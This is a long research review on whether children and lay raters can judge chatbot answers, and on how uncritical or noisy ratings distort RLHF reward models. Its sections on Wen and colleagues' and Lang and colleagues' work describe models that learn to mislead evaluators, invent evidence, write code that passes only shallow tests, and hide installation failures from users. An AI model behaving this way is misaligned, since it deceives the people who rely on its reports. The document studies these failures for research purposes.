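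This does not mean that ten-year-olds agree more than adults on average, because yes-sayers and no-sayers cancel out in the acquiescence rate. A class could have many of both and still score zero. A ten-year-old's thumbs up may therefore depend a lot on which child gave it. A developer could compare each rating with that child's usual rating, but this requires several ratings per child, and most users leave very few.

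### Two decades of smiley faces

Many researchers who test games and gadgets with children measure enjoyment with the Smileyometer, a row of five faces running from "Awful" to "Brilliant" that Janet Read and colleagues introduced in 2002. Read's team based the faces on children's drawings. They gave the middle face a slight smile because children took a straight mouth to mean boredom or irritation. As a result, the scale arguably has three happy faces and only two unhappy ones.

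*Using the Smileyometer to measure UX with children* (Read and Horton, 2025) reviews how researchers have used the scale, drawing on 87 papers. High scores are common, especially from younger children. In the first studies, with children aged 6 to 10, about 60% chose the top score both before and after an activity. In another study, 22 of 26 children aged 3 to 5 chose one of the top two faces.

Younger children also distinguish less between products. In a 2006 study of online games, more than 40% of children aged 7 to 9 gave every game the same score, compared with fewer than 10% of those aged 12 and 13. Some of the high scores are probably sincere, since researchers seldom make children sit through something unpleasant. In one study where children had trickier interactions with a robot, some chose "Awful".

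Read and Horton added two new studies. In the larger one, 135 children aged 8 to 11 played four physical games and rated the first three, each before and after playing it. The researchers thought the children were having the most fun with Shark, a plastic toy whose teeth players press down until it "bites" somebody. Shark also had the highest average rating after play, 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.5 to 3.7 for the other three games. Only 4 of the 135 children chose "Brilliant" every time. This is good evidence that children of this age can use the scale to distinguish between experiences, although it comes partly from the scale's inventor.

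The order of the games may also have affected the ratings. The card game Top Trumps averaged 3.95 when children played it first and 3.33 when they played it third. That drop is nearly as large as Shark's lead over the other games. Each average comes from only 30 or 40 children, so some of the drop may be due to chance.

The other new study involved 3- and 4-year-olds, who rated learning activities over several weeks. The share who chose "Brilliant" both before and after an activity rose from 14% in the first week to 40% in the fourth. Adults marked many of the sheets for the children. One researcher could not tell whether the children understood the scale or were just obeying an instruction to point at a face. Another saw a child choose "not very good" while clearly enjoying the activity.

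Practice may help. Before asking children aged 4 to 10 about a robot, one team had them use the faces to rate ice cream, broccoli and stubbing a toe. This shows children that they can choose the unhappy faces and lets the researchers check whether each child can use the scale.

These ratings are all about enjoyment, and a nine-year-old knows best whether she enjoyed a game. The ten-year-old who gave the invented chapter a thumbs up may have accurately rated how enjoyable it was, even though it was false.

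### Good explanations and trusted machines

In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether young children notice when an explanation explains nothing. They interviewed 310 children aged 4 to 6 over video calls. Each child heard two explanations for each of five science topics, such as how fish breathe underwater. One explanation supposedly came from the voice assistant the child knew best (Alexa, Siri or Google Home), and the other from a child in the first experiment and a teacher in the second.

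One of the two sources always gave real explanations, for example that a light comes on because the circuit is complete and electricity can flow. The other gave circular ones, for example that the light comes on because somebody turned on the switch and it gives us light. At the end, the children rated each source as "very good" or "not very good" at explaining, which is close to a thumbs up or down.

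Most children called the voice assistant good whether its explanations were real or circular. Most also called the teacher good when her explanations were real, but when her explanations were circular, the children were about evenly split. A company that collected such ratings for a voice assistant would get mostly positive ratings for both kinds of explanation.

The children were somewhat sensitive to the assistant's explanations. In the experiment with the teacher, those who mostly sided with the assistant were more likely to do so when its explanations were real. When the teacher gave the real explanations, the children were evenly divided over whether the teacher or the assistant was better at answering science questions. Six-year-olds favoured the teacher more than four-year-olds did.

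The comparison wasn't quite fair to the teacher, because the children knew the assistant from their own lives, while the teacher was a stranger they saw only in a picture. Their own teacher might have done better. The experimenter read out every explanation, so the children can't have preferred the assistant for its voice.

Other experiments found young children more discriminating. Haber and colleagues cite work in which three-year-olds preferred to learn from an accurate robot over an inaccurate one. *The Quantity-Competence Presumption* (Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro, 2026) examines what children do when they can't check accuracy. In the study, 115 Parisian children aged about 4 to 11 watched two puppets talk about things that do not exist. One puppet said that "a dibleur is a dibleur", which is true but useless. The other said that a dibleur is a bird, which might have been wrong. When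 asked which puppet was best at explaining things, 98 of 114 children chose the more informative one. The preference appeared on some measures at four and on all of them by five.

The researchers tested another 110 children with familiar words. One puppet said that a shoe is a shoe, and the other said that a bird is a shoe. These children trusted the accurate but useless puppet more. So even four-year-olds will turn away from an informative speaker who is obviously wrong.

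In a second study, 159 children aged 4 to 10 judged which of two speakers knew more, and they tended to pick the one who gave more detail. From about five, they did so even when the speakers contradicted each other, as when one said that dibleurs are fruits and the other said that they are birds with very long yellow beaks. By about the same age, they gave less credit for padding, such as saying that a bird has eyes and a beak, so they weren't simply counting words.

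These findings seem to conflict with the ones on voice assistants, perhaps because children use the quality of an explanation mainly to decide between sources when they have no favourite. The children had no favourite at the start between Bernard and colleagues' puppets, but those in Haber and colleagues' experiments already preferred the assistant before hearing any explanation. The circular explanations about fish and lights also sounded more like real answers than "a dibleur is a dibleur".

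People usually find it hard to invent a consistent account of something they know nothing about, so it is sensible to treat detail as a sign that a person knows the subject. Language models can invent such accounts easily. The chatbot that invented the scene with the missing dog gave the girl plenty of detail, while an honest answer would have told her nothing about the chapter. Bernard and colleagues did not test a speaker who admits not knowing, but their results suggest that children who can't check an answer may rate an invented one above an honest "I don't know".

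### Spotting mistakes in AI output

Children are much better at catching mistakes when they already know the answer. In *AI just keeps guessing* (Dangol, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 21 children aged 6 to 11 at a summer camp in Seattle solved puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. In these puzzles, the player works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The children then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to solve the same puzzles.

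The children expected the AI to succeed. One six-year-old reasoned that AI "kind of knows everything". When the AI's grid appeared beside their own, they saw at once that it was wrong and burst out laughing. Even children who could not yet read fluently noticed the errors. In a second session, they typed hints for the model and checked whether each new attempt was closer to correct.

The children had solved the puzzle first, so they could compare GPT-4o's answer with their own, and the coloured grids made the difference visible. Children rating a paragraph about a chapter they haven't read would have neither advantage. GPT-4o is also an old model by the standards of late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes that are obvious to a six-year-old, and their remaining mistakes are probably harder for children to see.

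Children also judge text better when they know the subject. Dangol and colleagues describe research with children aged 8 to 13 in which those who knew a lot about Pokémon or *Star Wars* easily caught ChatGPT's errors about them. On unfamiliar subjects, children tend to be too trusting. Middle school pupils in another study accepted a wrong technical answer because it was neatly organised. They also believed that a list of invented scientific papers was real because the titles and dates looked plausible.

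Children sometimes miss even obvious errors. A teacher told the *New York Times* about eighth graders, who are usually 13 or 14, researching prophets for a lesson on the graphic novel *Persepolis*. An AI-assisted search returned the claim that Moses got chocolate stains out of T-shirts, and they wrote it down. They may have been copying without reading, in which case more knowledge would not have helped. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that children who are able to catch an error may still miss it because they aren't checking.

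*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which learners adopted wrong answers less often when the chatbot expressed uncertainty. But the learners might still have rated confident answers higher, in which case training on their ratings could remove the expressions of uncertainty that had protected them.

### Wrong on purpose and still trustworthy

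Ozturk and colleagues studied what some children prefer when they design chatbots themselves. In three education programmes, 115 pupils from second grade to the end of high school built 119 chatbots. They wrote each chatbot's purpose and rules, and set sliders from 1 to 3 for traits such as how confident it sounded and how openly it explained its limits.

Younger pupils wanted more confidence, with an average setting of 2.68 in elementary school, 2.62 in middle school and 2.29 in high school. The average setting for openness about limits rose with age, from 2.18 in elementary school to 2.28 in middle school and 2.59 in high school. Age may not fully explain these differences, because the youngest pupils came from rural summer schools and built talking toys, the middle schoolers attended a two-day camp, and only 15 high school pupils took part, all online.

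Of the 34 chatbots that middle schoolers built for hobbies, 5 were meant to give wrong answers and another 5 to talk nonsense or wander off topic. One pupil, who had built one of these and another meant to give right answers, called both "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were meant to do.

One pupil used "trustworthy" to mean that a chatbot did its job reliably, whether or not its answers were correct. Another pupil turned the confidence of a deliberately wrong chatbot "way up", but set an academic chatbot's confidence to medium so that it would accept corrections. That pupil clearly knew that sounding right is different from being right. These were only two pupils in a small group, and most of the chatbots were not designed to be wrong.

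Still, children's thumbs up could mislead a reward model. When a child asks for a ridiculous answer and gets one, a thumbs up is a fair rating, and the request is included in the reward model's input. But if the child wanted a joke without saying so, nothing in the log explains why a false answer got a thumbs up.

### What children of each age can judge

No researcher has given the same rating task to children of every age from 2 to 18, so any division by age has to combine results from very different experiments. The age boundaries below are approximate, and individual children will differ a lot.

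| Age | More likely to be informative | Less likely to be informative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–3 | Pointing to a favourite among things they can see | Spoken answers to yes-no or either-or questions |
| 4–6 | Which of two speakers is obviously wrong about something familiar | Whether a trusted voice assistant explained something well; agreement with statements |
| 7–11 | Which of several activities was the most fun; mistakes in a puzzle they have solved or a subject they know well | Whether an answer on an unfamiliar subject is true; one child's score compared with another's |
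| 12–18 | Finer differences between products; whether a chatbot did what they wanted | Whether a polished answer on an unfamiliar subject is true |

A rater's knowledge of the subject seems to matter at least as much as age. An eight-year-old who loves Pokémon may judge an answer about Pokémon better than most adults a company could hire. She would judge an answer about medicine poorly, as would many of those adults.

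None of the researchers described here trained a reward model on children's ratings or compared one with a model trained on adults' ratings. Haber and colleagues came closest to measuring what a company would need to know, because they collected good-or-bad verdicts on explanations whose quality they had set in advance. But the children in their study were 4 to 6 years old, heard every explanation from an adult and judged each source as a whole.

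A more direct test would use children old enough to type their own questions. Researchers could ask a class to rate accurate and invented summaries of a chapter that only half the pupils had read. If only the pupils who had read the chapter preferred the accurate summaries, the problem would be a lack of knowledge. If those pupils approved of the invented summaries too, helping children to check facts would not be enough.

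## People who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one

Suppose the girl shows her father the chatbot's reply about chapter six before she does her homework. He reads it slowly, and nobody is waiting for his verdict. He has a university degree and is happy to disagree with a machine, but he hasn't read the novel either. The scene with the missing dog is well written and sounds like something from a children's book, so he tells her it looks fine. He isn't acquiescing or deferring, but his approval gives no more information about chapter six than hers did.

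### Judging by what shows

When raters cannot observe whether an answer is right, they estimate it from what they can observe, such as how fluent, long, confident or warm it is. This is often sensible. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time when it sounds confident and 60% of the time when it sounds hesitant. A rater who knows nothing about the subject compares one answer of each kind, and only one of the two is right. If the chatbot's errors are independent, the chance that the confident answer is the right one is:

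(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 73%

A rater who always picked the more confident answer would choose the better one nearly three times in four. But this depends on the chatbot sounding hesitant when it is more likely to be wrong. If it sounds equally sure of everything, the rater can only guess.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on behavioural research to argue that people without a ready-made preference often construct one from whatever stands out. They expect ratings to mean more when one answer is clearly better than the other, though that only helps if the rater can see the difference.

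### Confidence, length and citations

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early test of what raters overlook. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts, mostly by language models, for ten kinds of error. Another group gave the same texts overall scores from 1 to 5. Agreement among the checkers, where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 on whether the model had refused the request but only 0.64 on whether it had made factual errors. Checking a fact takes more work than spotting a refusal. Refusals lowered the overall scores the most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

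These raters were paying attention. When the researchers inserted an answer to a different prompt, the raters scored it below the answer next to it more than 97% of the time. But they also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of things they had not checked.

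In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues secretly instructed the models to sound either authoritative or unsure, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in the assertive answers. They also thought the unsure answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, probably because the unsure answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' checks are not a neutral standard, but strictness alone would not easily explain why their disagreement with the crowdworkers varied with how confident the answers sounded.

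Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones. They asked 301 US adults to read models' answers, usually with explanations, and estimate the chance that each answer was correct. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one about 59% or 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

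Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". When people overruled a model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. The researchers deliberately chose many questions that were hard for the models. In ordinary use most answers would be right, so people would be misled less often, but they would probably be no better at spotting the wrong ones.

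Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes from people who had asked a question and compared answers from two anonymous chatbots, nearly all of which could search the web. They added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula to see which ones went with winning. Longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win. In a sample of about 800 conversations, they also checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. Irrelevant citations went with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29.

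These are correlations, and chatbots that cite more pages may be better in other ways. When users wanted a quick fact, length mattered less than half as much as it did overall, so they weren't judging by length alone.

A model's explanations can also make people more confident in predicting its behavior without making them much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Reading the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

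Raters who take longer may not judge much more accurately. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims, some with retrieved documents and some with a model's explanations. The time they spent barely correlated with their accuracy (0.10), and people with this help were often confident when they were wrong.

Raters do better when they have the evidence and can see a difference. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports a small check in which eight people compared 96 pairs of answers using the relevant source material. They called 39 pairs equally good. In the other 57, they chose the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times (72%). A language model had assigned those scores, so this is only a rough measure of how often the raters were right.

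### Evaluators with three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training could make models' mistakes harder to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a second model wrote a program to solve a problem. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards.

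The 35 evaluators for the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes and could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read. The ten evaluators for the programming task were computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python. They had ten minutes and could run the program on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

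The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward model that had learned from ordinary users' comparisons of chatbot answers. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because the evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

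| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading; judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading; general chatbot comparisons | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming; two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved of their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The evaluators in the top row had error rates above 50%, so they would have done better by tossing a coin. They had not become lazier, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after the models were trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

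After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote denser code that evaluators found harder to follow, so they relied on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but the evaluator's first test showed it was wrong.

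Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and published serious objections in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, the reward model never received the passage, so it could only score how good an argument sounded. The model in training was given such a short piece of the passage that at least 86% of the questions were unanswerable. When they reran the training, the model learned to choose the same answer, A or B, almost every time and then argue for it.

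They then gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Training with the general reward model now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, though they found its setup had also cut off about a third of the problems.

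Wen's team replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. Their reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong.

The critique seems right that the experiment is weak evidence about RLHF in general, but it is still useful evidence about raters who cannot judge. A reward model that scores arguments about a passage it cannot see is in the same position as the father. The model trained on those scores fooled people who had the passage but too little time to read it. When the reward could depend on the passage, the model learned to answer correctly. Wen and colleagues had similarly found that models they trained directly on correctness misled evaluators far less.

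### Raters who see only part of the work

The father could check chapter six if he borrowed the book. Users often have no such option when a chatbot reads web pages or runs commands in the background and they see only the result. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF would teach a model in this situation. They assumed generously that raters know what they want and reason consistently from what they see. Such a rater considers everything that might have happened and weights the value of each possibility, s, by how likely it seems:

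apparent value = Σ P(s | what the rater saw) × value of s

A reward model that learns from these raters' comparisons will learn apparent values, and training will then maximise those instead of the true ones.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software for a user who sees only a log. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful installation is worth 10 to the user and a failure with a visible error −5. The assistant can also suppress errors, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because it takes longer to find. Half of all attempts succeed, and the log shows when they do. If the log shows neither a success nor an error, the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, which is worth 0. The user therefore values a hidden failure at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

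| What the assistant does | True average value | Apparent average value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tries, and leaves errors visible | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries, and hides errors | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 |

Leaving errors visible is best for the user, but training favours hiding them. With these numbers, training stops favouring this only if the user thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above five in six when the log shows no errors.

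Distrust causes a different problem. Suppose another installation always works if the assistant attempts it, and the log is normally silent unless there is an error. The assistant can also print a long report, but having to read through it reduces the value to the user from 10 to 8. If she thinks silence is equally likely to mean success or no attempt, she values a silent log at 5 and the long report at 8, so training favours the report. More trust doesn't fix this, because if she is 90% sure that silence means success, she values a silent log at 9 even when the assistant has skipped the installation. In a simulation with a user this trusting, Lang and colleagues found that the assistant learned to skip it.

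They call the hiding of failures deceptive inflation and the costly display of successes overjustification. They compare the latter to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was thorough, which leaves no time to plan the next steps. The two problems follow from simple arithmetic. On average:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

If training favours some behaviour over the one that is truly best, that behaviour must look better to the rater despite being worse. Compared with the best behaviour, the rater must either overestimate it more (deceptive inflation) or underestimate it less even though its true value is lower (overjustification). Lang and colleagues prove this for unlimited comparisons in which what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

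The gap would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly. The user would then know how often silence hides a failure, just as the father would discount the summary if he knew how often the chatbot invents chapters. Developers could also build the rater's limited view into the learning method. In four simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a method that was given what the user would believe on seeing each log found it in three. But developers seldom know what users believe, and even when they do, the comparisons sometimes contain too little information.

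### Feeling taught

Teaching provides a well-measured case outside AI, because researchers can test students and compare the results with how much the students think they learned. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison with 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard, randomly divided into two groups. For a class on static equilibrium, one group heard a polished lecture while the other worked on the same problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. The two groups swapped methods for a class on fluids. The handouts, slides and solutions were identical.

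After each class, the students said how far they agreed with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", and then took a 12-question test. Their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower after group work than after a lecture, but their test scores were 0.46 standard deviations higher. They also rated the teaching in lectures more highly. Deslauriers and colleagues think students mistook the effort of solving problems for a sign of learning less, and the smoothness of a lecture for a sign of learning more.

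An AI tutor trained on those ratings would have favoured the method that taught less. But students do not always give higher ratings to the less effective method. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment with 146 medical students. Interactive sessions raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations and the feeling of learning by 0.56. The medical students had already done a year of team-based learning, and each discussion took only a minute or two, so the effort may have felt more normal.

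A survey in *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* is consistent with the Harvard result. In courses with a lot of group work, 67.5% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little. The survey compared different courses, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Together, the studies suggest that students' feeling of learning can move in the same direction as their actual learning or in the opposite direction, and only a test shows which.

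### When the work exceeds the expert

Whether a person can judge an answer depends on the answer, the evidence available and the time they have. Many of the people in these experiments were well educated, but the Harvard students could not tell which class had taught them more, and Wen's programmers approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. The rickshaw drivers in Bangalore could easily see which video was worse, although they didn't always say so.

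Expertise helps raters when it matches the question and they have enough time to use it, so a company can't solve the problem by hiring only graduates. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who spot-check their own models can be misled in the same way as other evaluators. Lang and colleagues note that checking everything a model has done takes longer as its tasks become more complex. A specialist who could find a mistake in a week may have only ten minutes to rate the work. Researchers have proposed helping such raters by having models criticise or debate answers.

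This failure is also harder to notice than acquiescence. Someone who agrees with both a statement and its opposite contradicts themselves, but the father could give the same verdict every time, and so could every other parent who hasn't read the book. Their agreement would show only that the invented scene appeals to all of them.

### What a lay rater can see

People who cannot judge whether an answer is true can still judge other qualities. The girl knows whether she could follow the reply, whether it was too long, whether the tone was kind and whether it addressed what she meant to ask. She knows the last of these better than anyone else does. Miroyan and colleagues make this point about their users, whose prompts often left part of their purpose unstated. When three experts judged 100 of the same comparisons, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. Some of the disagreement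 may reflect users' mistakes, but some probably arose because the experts didn't know what the users wanted.

Readers also seem to agree more about clarity than about trustworthiness. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared human-written scientific texts with versions edited by a language model. They leaned towards the edited versions most strongly on clarity and excitement. On trustworthiness and authenticity, some clearly favoured the human texts and others the edited ones. Readers are the best judges of whether a text is clear to them, but whether they should trust it depends partly on facts outside the text.

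Even "I understood it" can mean either that the words were easy to follow or that the reader now understands the subject. Readers can directly observe whether the words were easy to follow, but the physics students and the people predicting GPT-4's answers show how unreliable the feeling of understanding a subject can be. A short test, such as applying the explanation to a new problem, would be better evidence.

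Some hidden qualities become visible later, as when the girl's teacher marks the homework. A rating she gives then would be much better evidence of accuracy than one she gives right after reading the reply. If the chatbot asks her immediately whether the reply was easy to follow, she can answer reliably. If it asks whether the scene is really in chapter six, she doesn't know, and she can't express that with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

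## What uncritical ratings do to the learned reward

The harm from uncritical ratings depends less on how many mistakes raters make than on whether those mistakes cancel out. The worked examples below use simple models to show why. Their shares and error rates are assumed for illustration and don't estimate how real raters behave.

### Yes-saying and thumbs ratings

Suppose a user gives a thumbs up to a share *a* of answers without judging them. When she does judge, she recognises a good answer with probability *s* and a bad one with probability *t*. Her chances of giving a thumbs up are:

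good answer: a + (1 − a)s

bad answer: a + (1 − a)(1 − t)

The difference between the two is her discernment, (1 − a)(s + t − 1). The table compares two users who are right 80% of the time when they judge (s = t = 0.8) but differ in how often they judge.

| | a = 0.1 | a = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good answers approved | 82% | 94% |
| Bad answers approved | 28% | 76% |
| Discernment | 54 points | 18 points |

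The second user approves of three quarters of bad answers, but she still approves of good ones more often. With enough ratings like hers, a developer could correctly rank two answers to the same prompt, because her tendency to approve raises the approval rates of both answers and the increase cancels out when the developer compares them.

Some training methods make this comparison automatically. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's reward counts only relative to the average for that prompt. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed GRPO when the checker that gives the rewards makes mistakes. The result depends on discernment (J in the paper), the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If J is above zero, wrong answers eventually disappear, and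 the checker's mistakes only slow this down. If J is zero, training makes no systematic progress, and if J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate.

Learning speed is proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. When half of the answers are bad, J is two thirds lower for the second user than for the first, but learning speed is lower by only a little over half, because the second user's ratings vary less. Rad and colleagues checked the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

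People's mistakes are less evenly spread than this artificial noise. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) checked the theory using program tests that were naturally too lenient. As the theory predicts for a positive J, wrong answers did not become more common in any of the three families of experiments, but in two of them they did not become rarer either. Close to half of the reward given in error went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated on predictable tasks. Training can therefore reward mistakes on particular subjects even when discernment is positive on average.

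Yes-saying causes a different problem when a developer fits one reward model to thumbs ratings from many users and prompts. Imagine a chatbot with a children's version that usually gives cheerful answers and an adult version that usually gives plain ones. The children rate like the second user in the table and the adults like the first. Both groups leave the same number of ratings, and half of the answers in each group are good. Of the answers that children get, 80% are cheerful, compared with 20% of those that adults get. Nobody's rating depends on cheerfulness, and the reward model cannot tell from the prompt which version someone was using. These are the approval rates it would learn:

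| | Plain answer | Cheerful answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 84.4% | 91.6% |
| Bad | 37.6% | 66.4% |

Cheerfulness appears to add about 7 points to a good answer and 29 to a bad one, but only because yes-sayers saw more of the cheerful answers. Comparing answers to the same prompt no longer helps, since one can be more cheerful than another. In this example, a good plain answer still beats a bad cheerful one. With these adults, the bad answer could score higher only if *a* were above 0.775 among the children and the reward model associated cheerfulness almost entirely with them.

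Topics can pick up unearned reward in the same way. If yes-sayers ask a lot about dinosaurs, answers about dinosaurs will score well. The extra reward cancels out when every candidate answer is about dinosaurs, but not when one candidate ends by steering the conversation towards them. If a company picked its highest-scoring conversations as examples for fine-tuning, it would also pick too many about dinosaurs, including some bad ones. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization doesn't compare answers to the same prompt either, so the extra reward doesn't automatically cancel out.

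### Guessing in pairwise comparisons

In a pairwise comparison, an uncritical rater may simply toss a coin. Suppose that careful raters prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and that half of all raters guess. A then wins:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65%

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds of winning. Guessing cuts it from ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 to ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62, about 45% of its former size. Establishing which answer is better with the same confidence then takes about 5.7 times as many labels, because the number needed is roughly proportional to P(1 − P)/(P − 0.5)², where P is the winner's share of choices. But A still has the higher reward, and more labels make that clearer.

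A rater who always picks the answer in the same position has the same effect once the developer shuffles the order. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that randomly swapping the two answers makes one-sided errors equally likely in both directions.

Most experiments on label noise flip a share of the labels instead of adding raters who guess. Since a guess is wrong half the time, flipping 25% of careful raters' labels has the same effect as having half of the raters guess. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets, equivalent to 60% of raters guessing. The reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. As the noise increased, their predictions moved towards 50% instead of reversing, as the arithmetic implies.

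*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model and labels that compared two answers on a seven-step scale, from much worse to much better. The model scored 84% on a standard test of reward models after training on the original labels, 80% when a quarter of the labels were random, 76% when half were, and 53%, close to chance, when all were.

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) prove that a model's errors stay near zero as long as the share of flipped labels is below a limit, which approaches 50% as the number of labels grows. The proof assumes that flips are random and that the cases calling for one choice look clearly different from those calling for the other. When the cases look more alike, the model needs many more labels.

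A language model trained on noisy labels can get worse quickly before the noise reaches that limit. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used a large reward model's preferences as the correct labels, corrupted some of them, and trained a small language model on the result. They then measured how often the trained model's answers beat the untrained model's. Below 30% noise, an extra 10 points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, but at 50% it made the model worse.

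The number of labels needed to identify the better response rises faster as guessing flips more of them, which helps explain the steeper drop. For a pair that careful raters split 80–20, going from 10% to 20% flipped labels doubles the number needed, while going from 30% to 40% more than quadruples it. A developer with a fixed set of labels may therefore see little harm when few labels are flipped but much more as the share grows.

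Estimates for real datasets fall in or near that steeper range. Gao and colleagues cite a finding that 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' choices on one benchmark were noisy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% noise in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of comparisons. Some of this noise is probably disagreement about values rather than mistakes. Raters also disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, so an average of 30% could mean that they judge tone reliably but mostly guess about chapters they haven't read.

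### A reliability parameter for each rater

To allow for differences in reliability, researchers often add a parameter, β, for each rater to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater i prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β_i(r_A − r_B)))

A β of 1 gives the ordinary formula. When β is 0, the rater picks at random, and when it is negative, they tend to pick the worse answer. As β grows, the rater makes fewer mistakes, even when the answers are close in quality. In the earlier example, a rater with a β of 0.45 would pick A 65% of the time, the same share as the crowd in which half of the raters guess.

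The two would differ on easier comparisons. If A led by 4 points, the rater with a β of 0.45 would pick it 86% of the time, and the half-guessing crowd would pick it 74% of the time. β suits a rater who is hurried or careless but notices large differences. It suits the father less well, because he can only guess about chapter six. An older approach assumes that a fixed share of answers is random. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Christiano and colleagues used this approach in 2017, with the share set at 10%.

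Raters may often choose the worse answer because the answers are close in quality, not only because their β is low. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) calculates how often raters are right when the quality of answers varies randomly. They are right about 67% of the time if β times the standard deviation of quality is 1, and about 78% if it is 2. Doubling the differences in quality therefore raises accuracy as much as doubling β. A company could mistake good raters for bad ones if it gave them answers of similar quality to compare.

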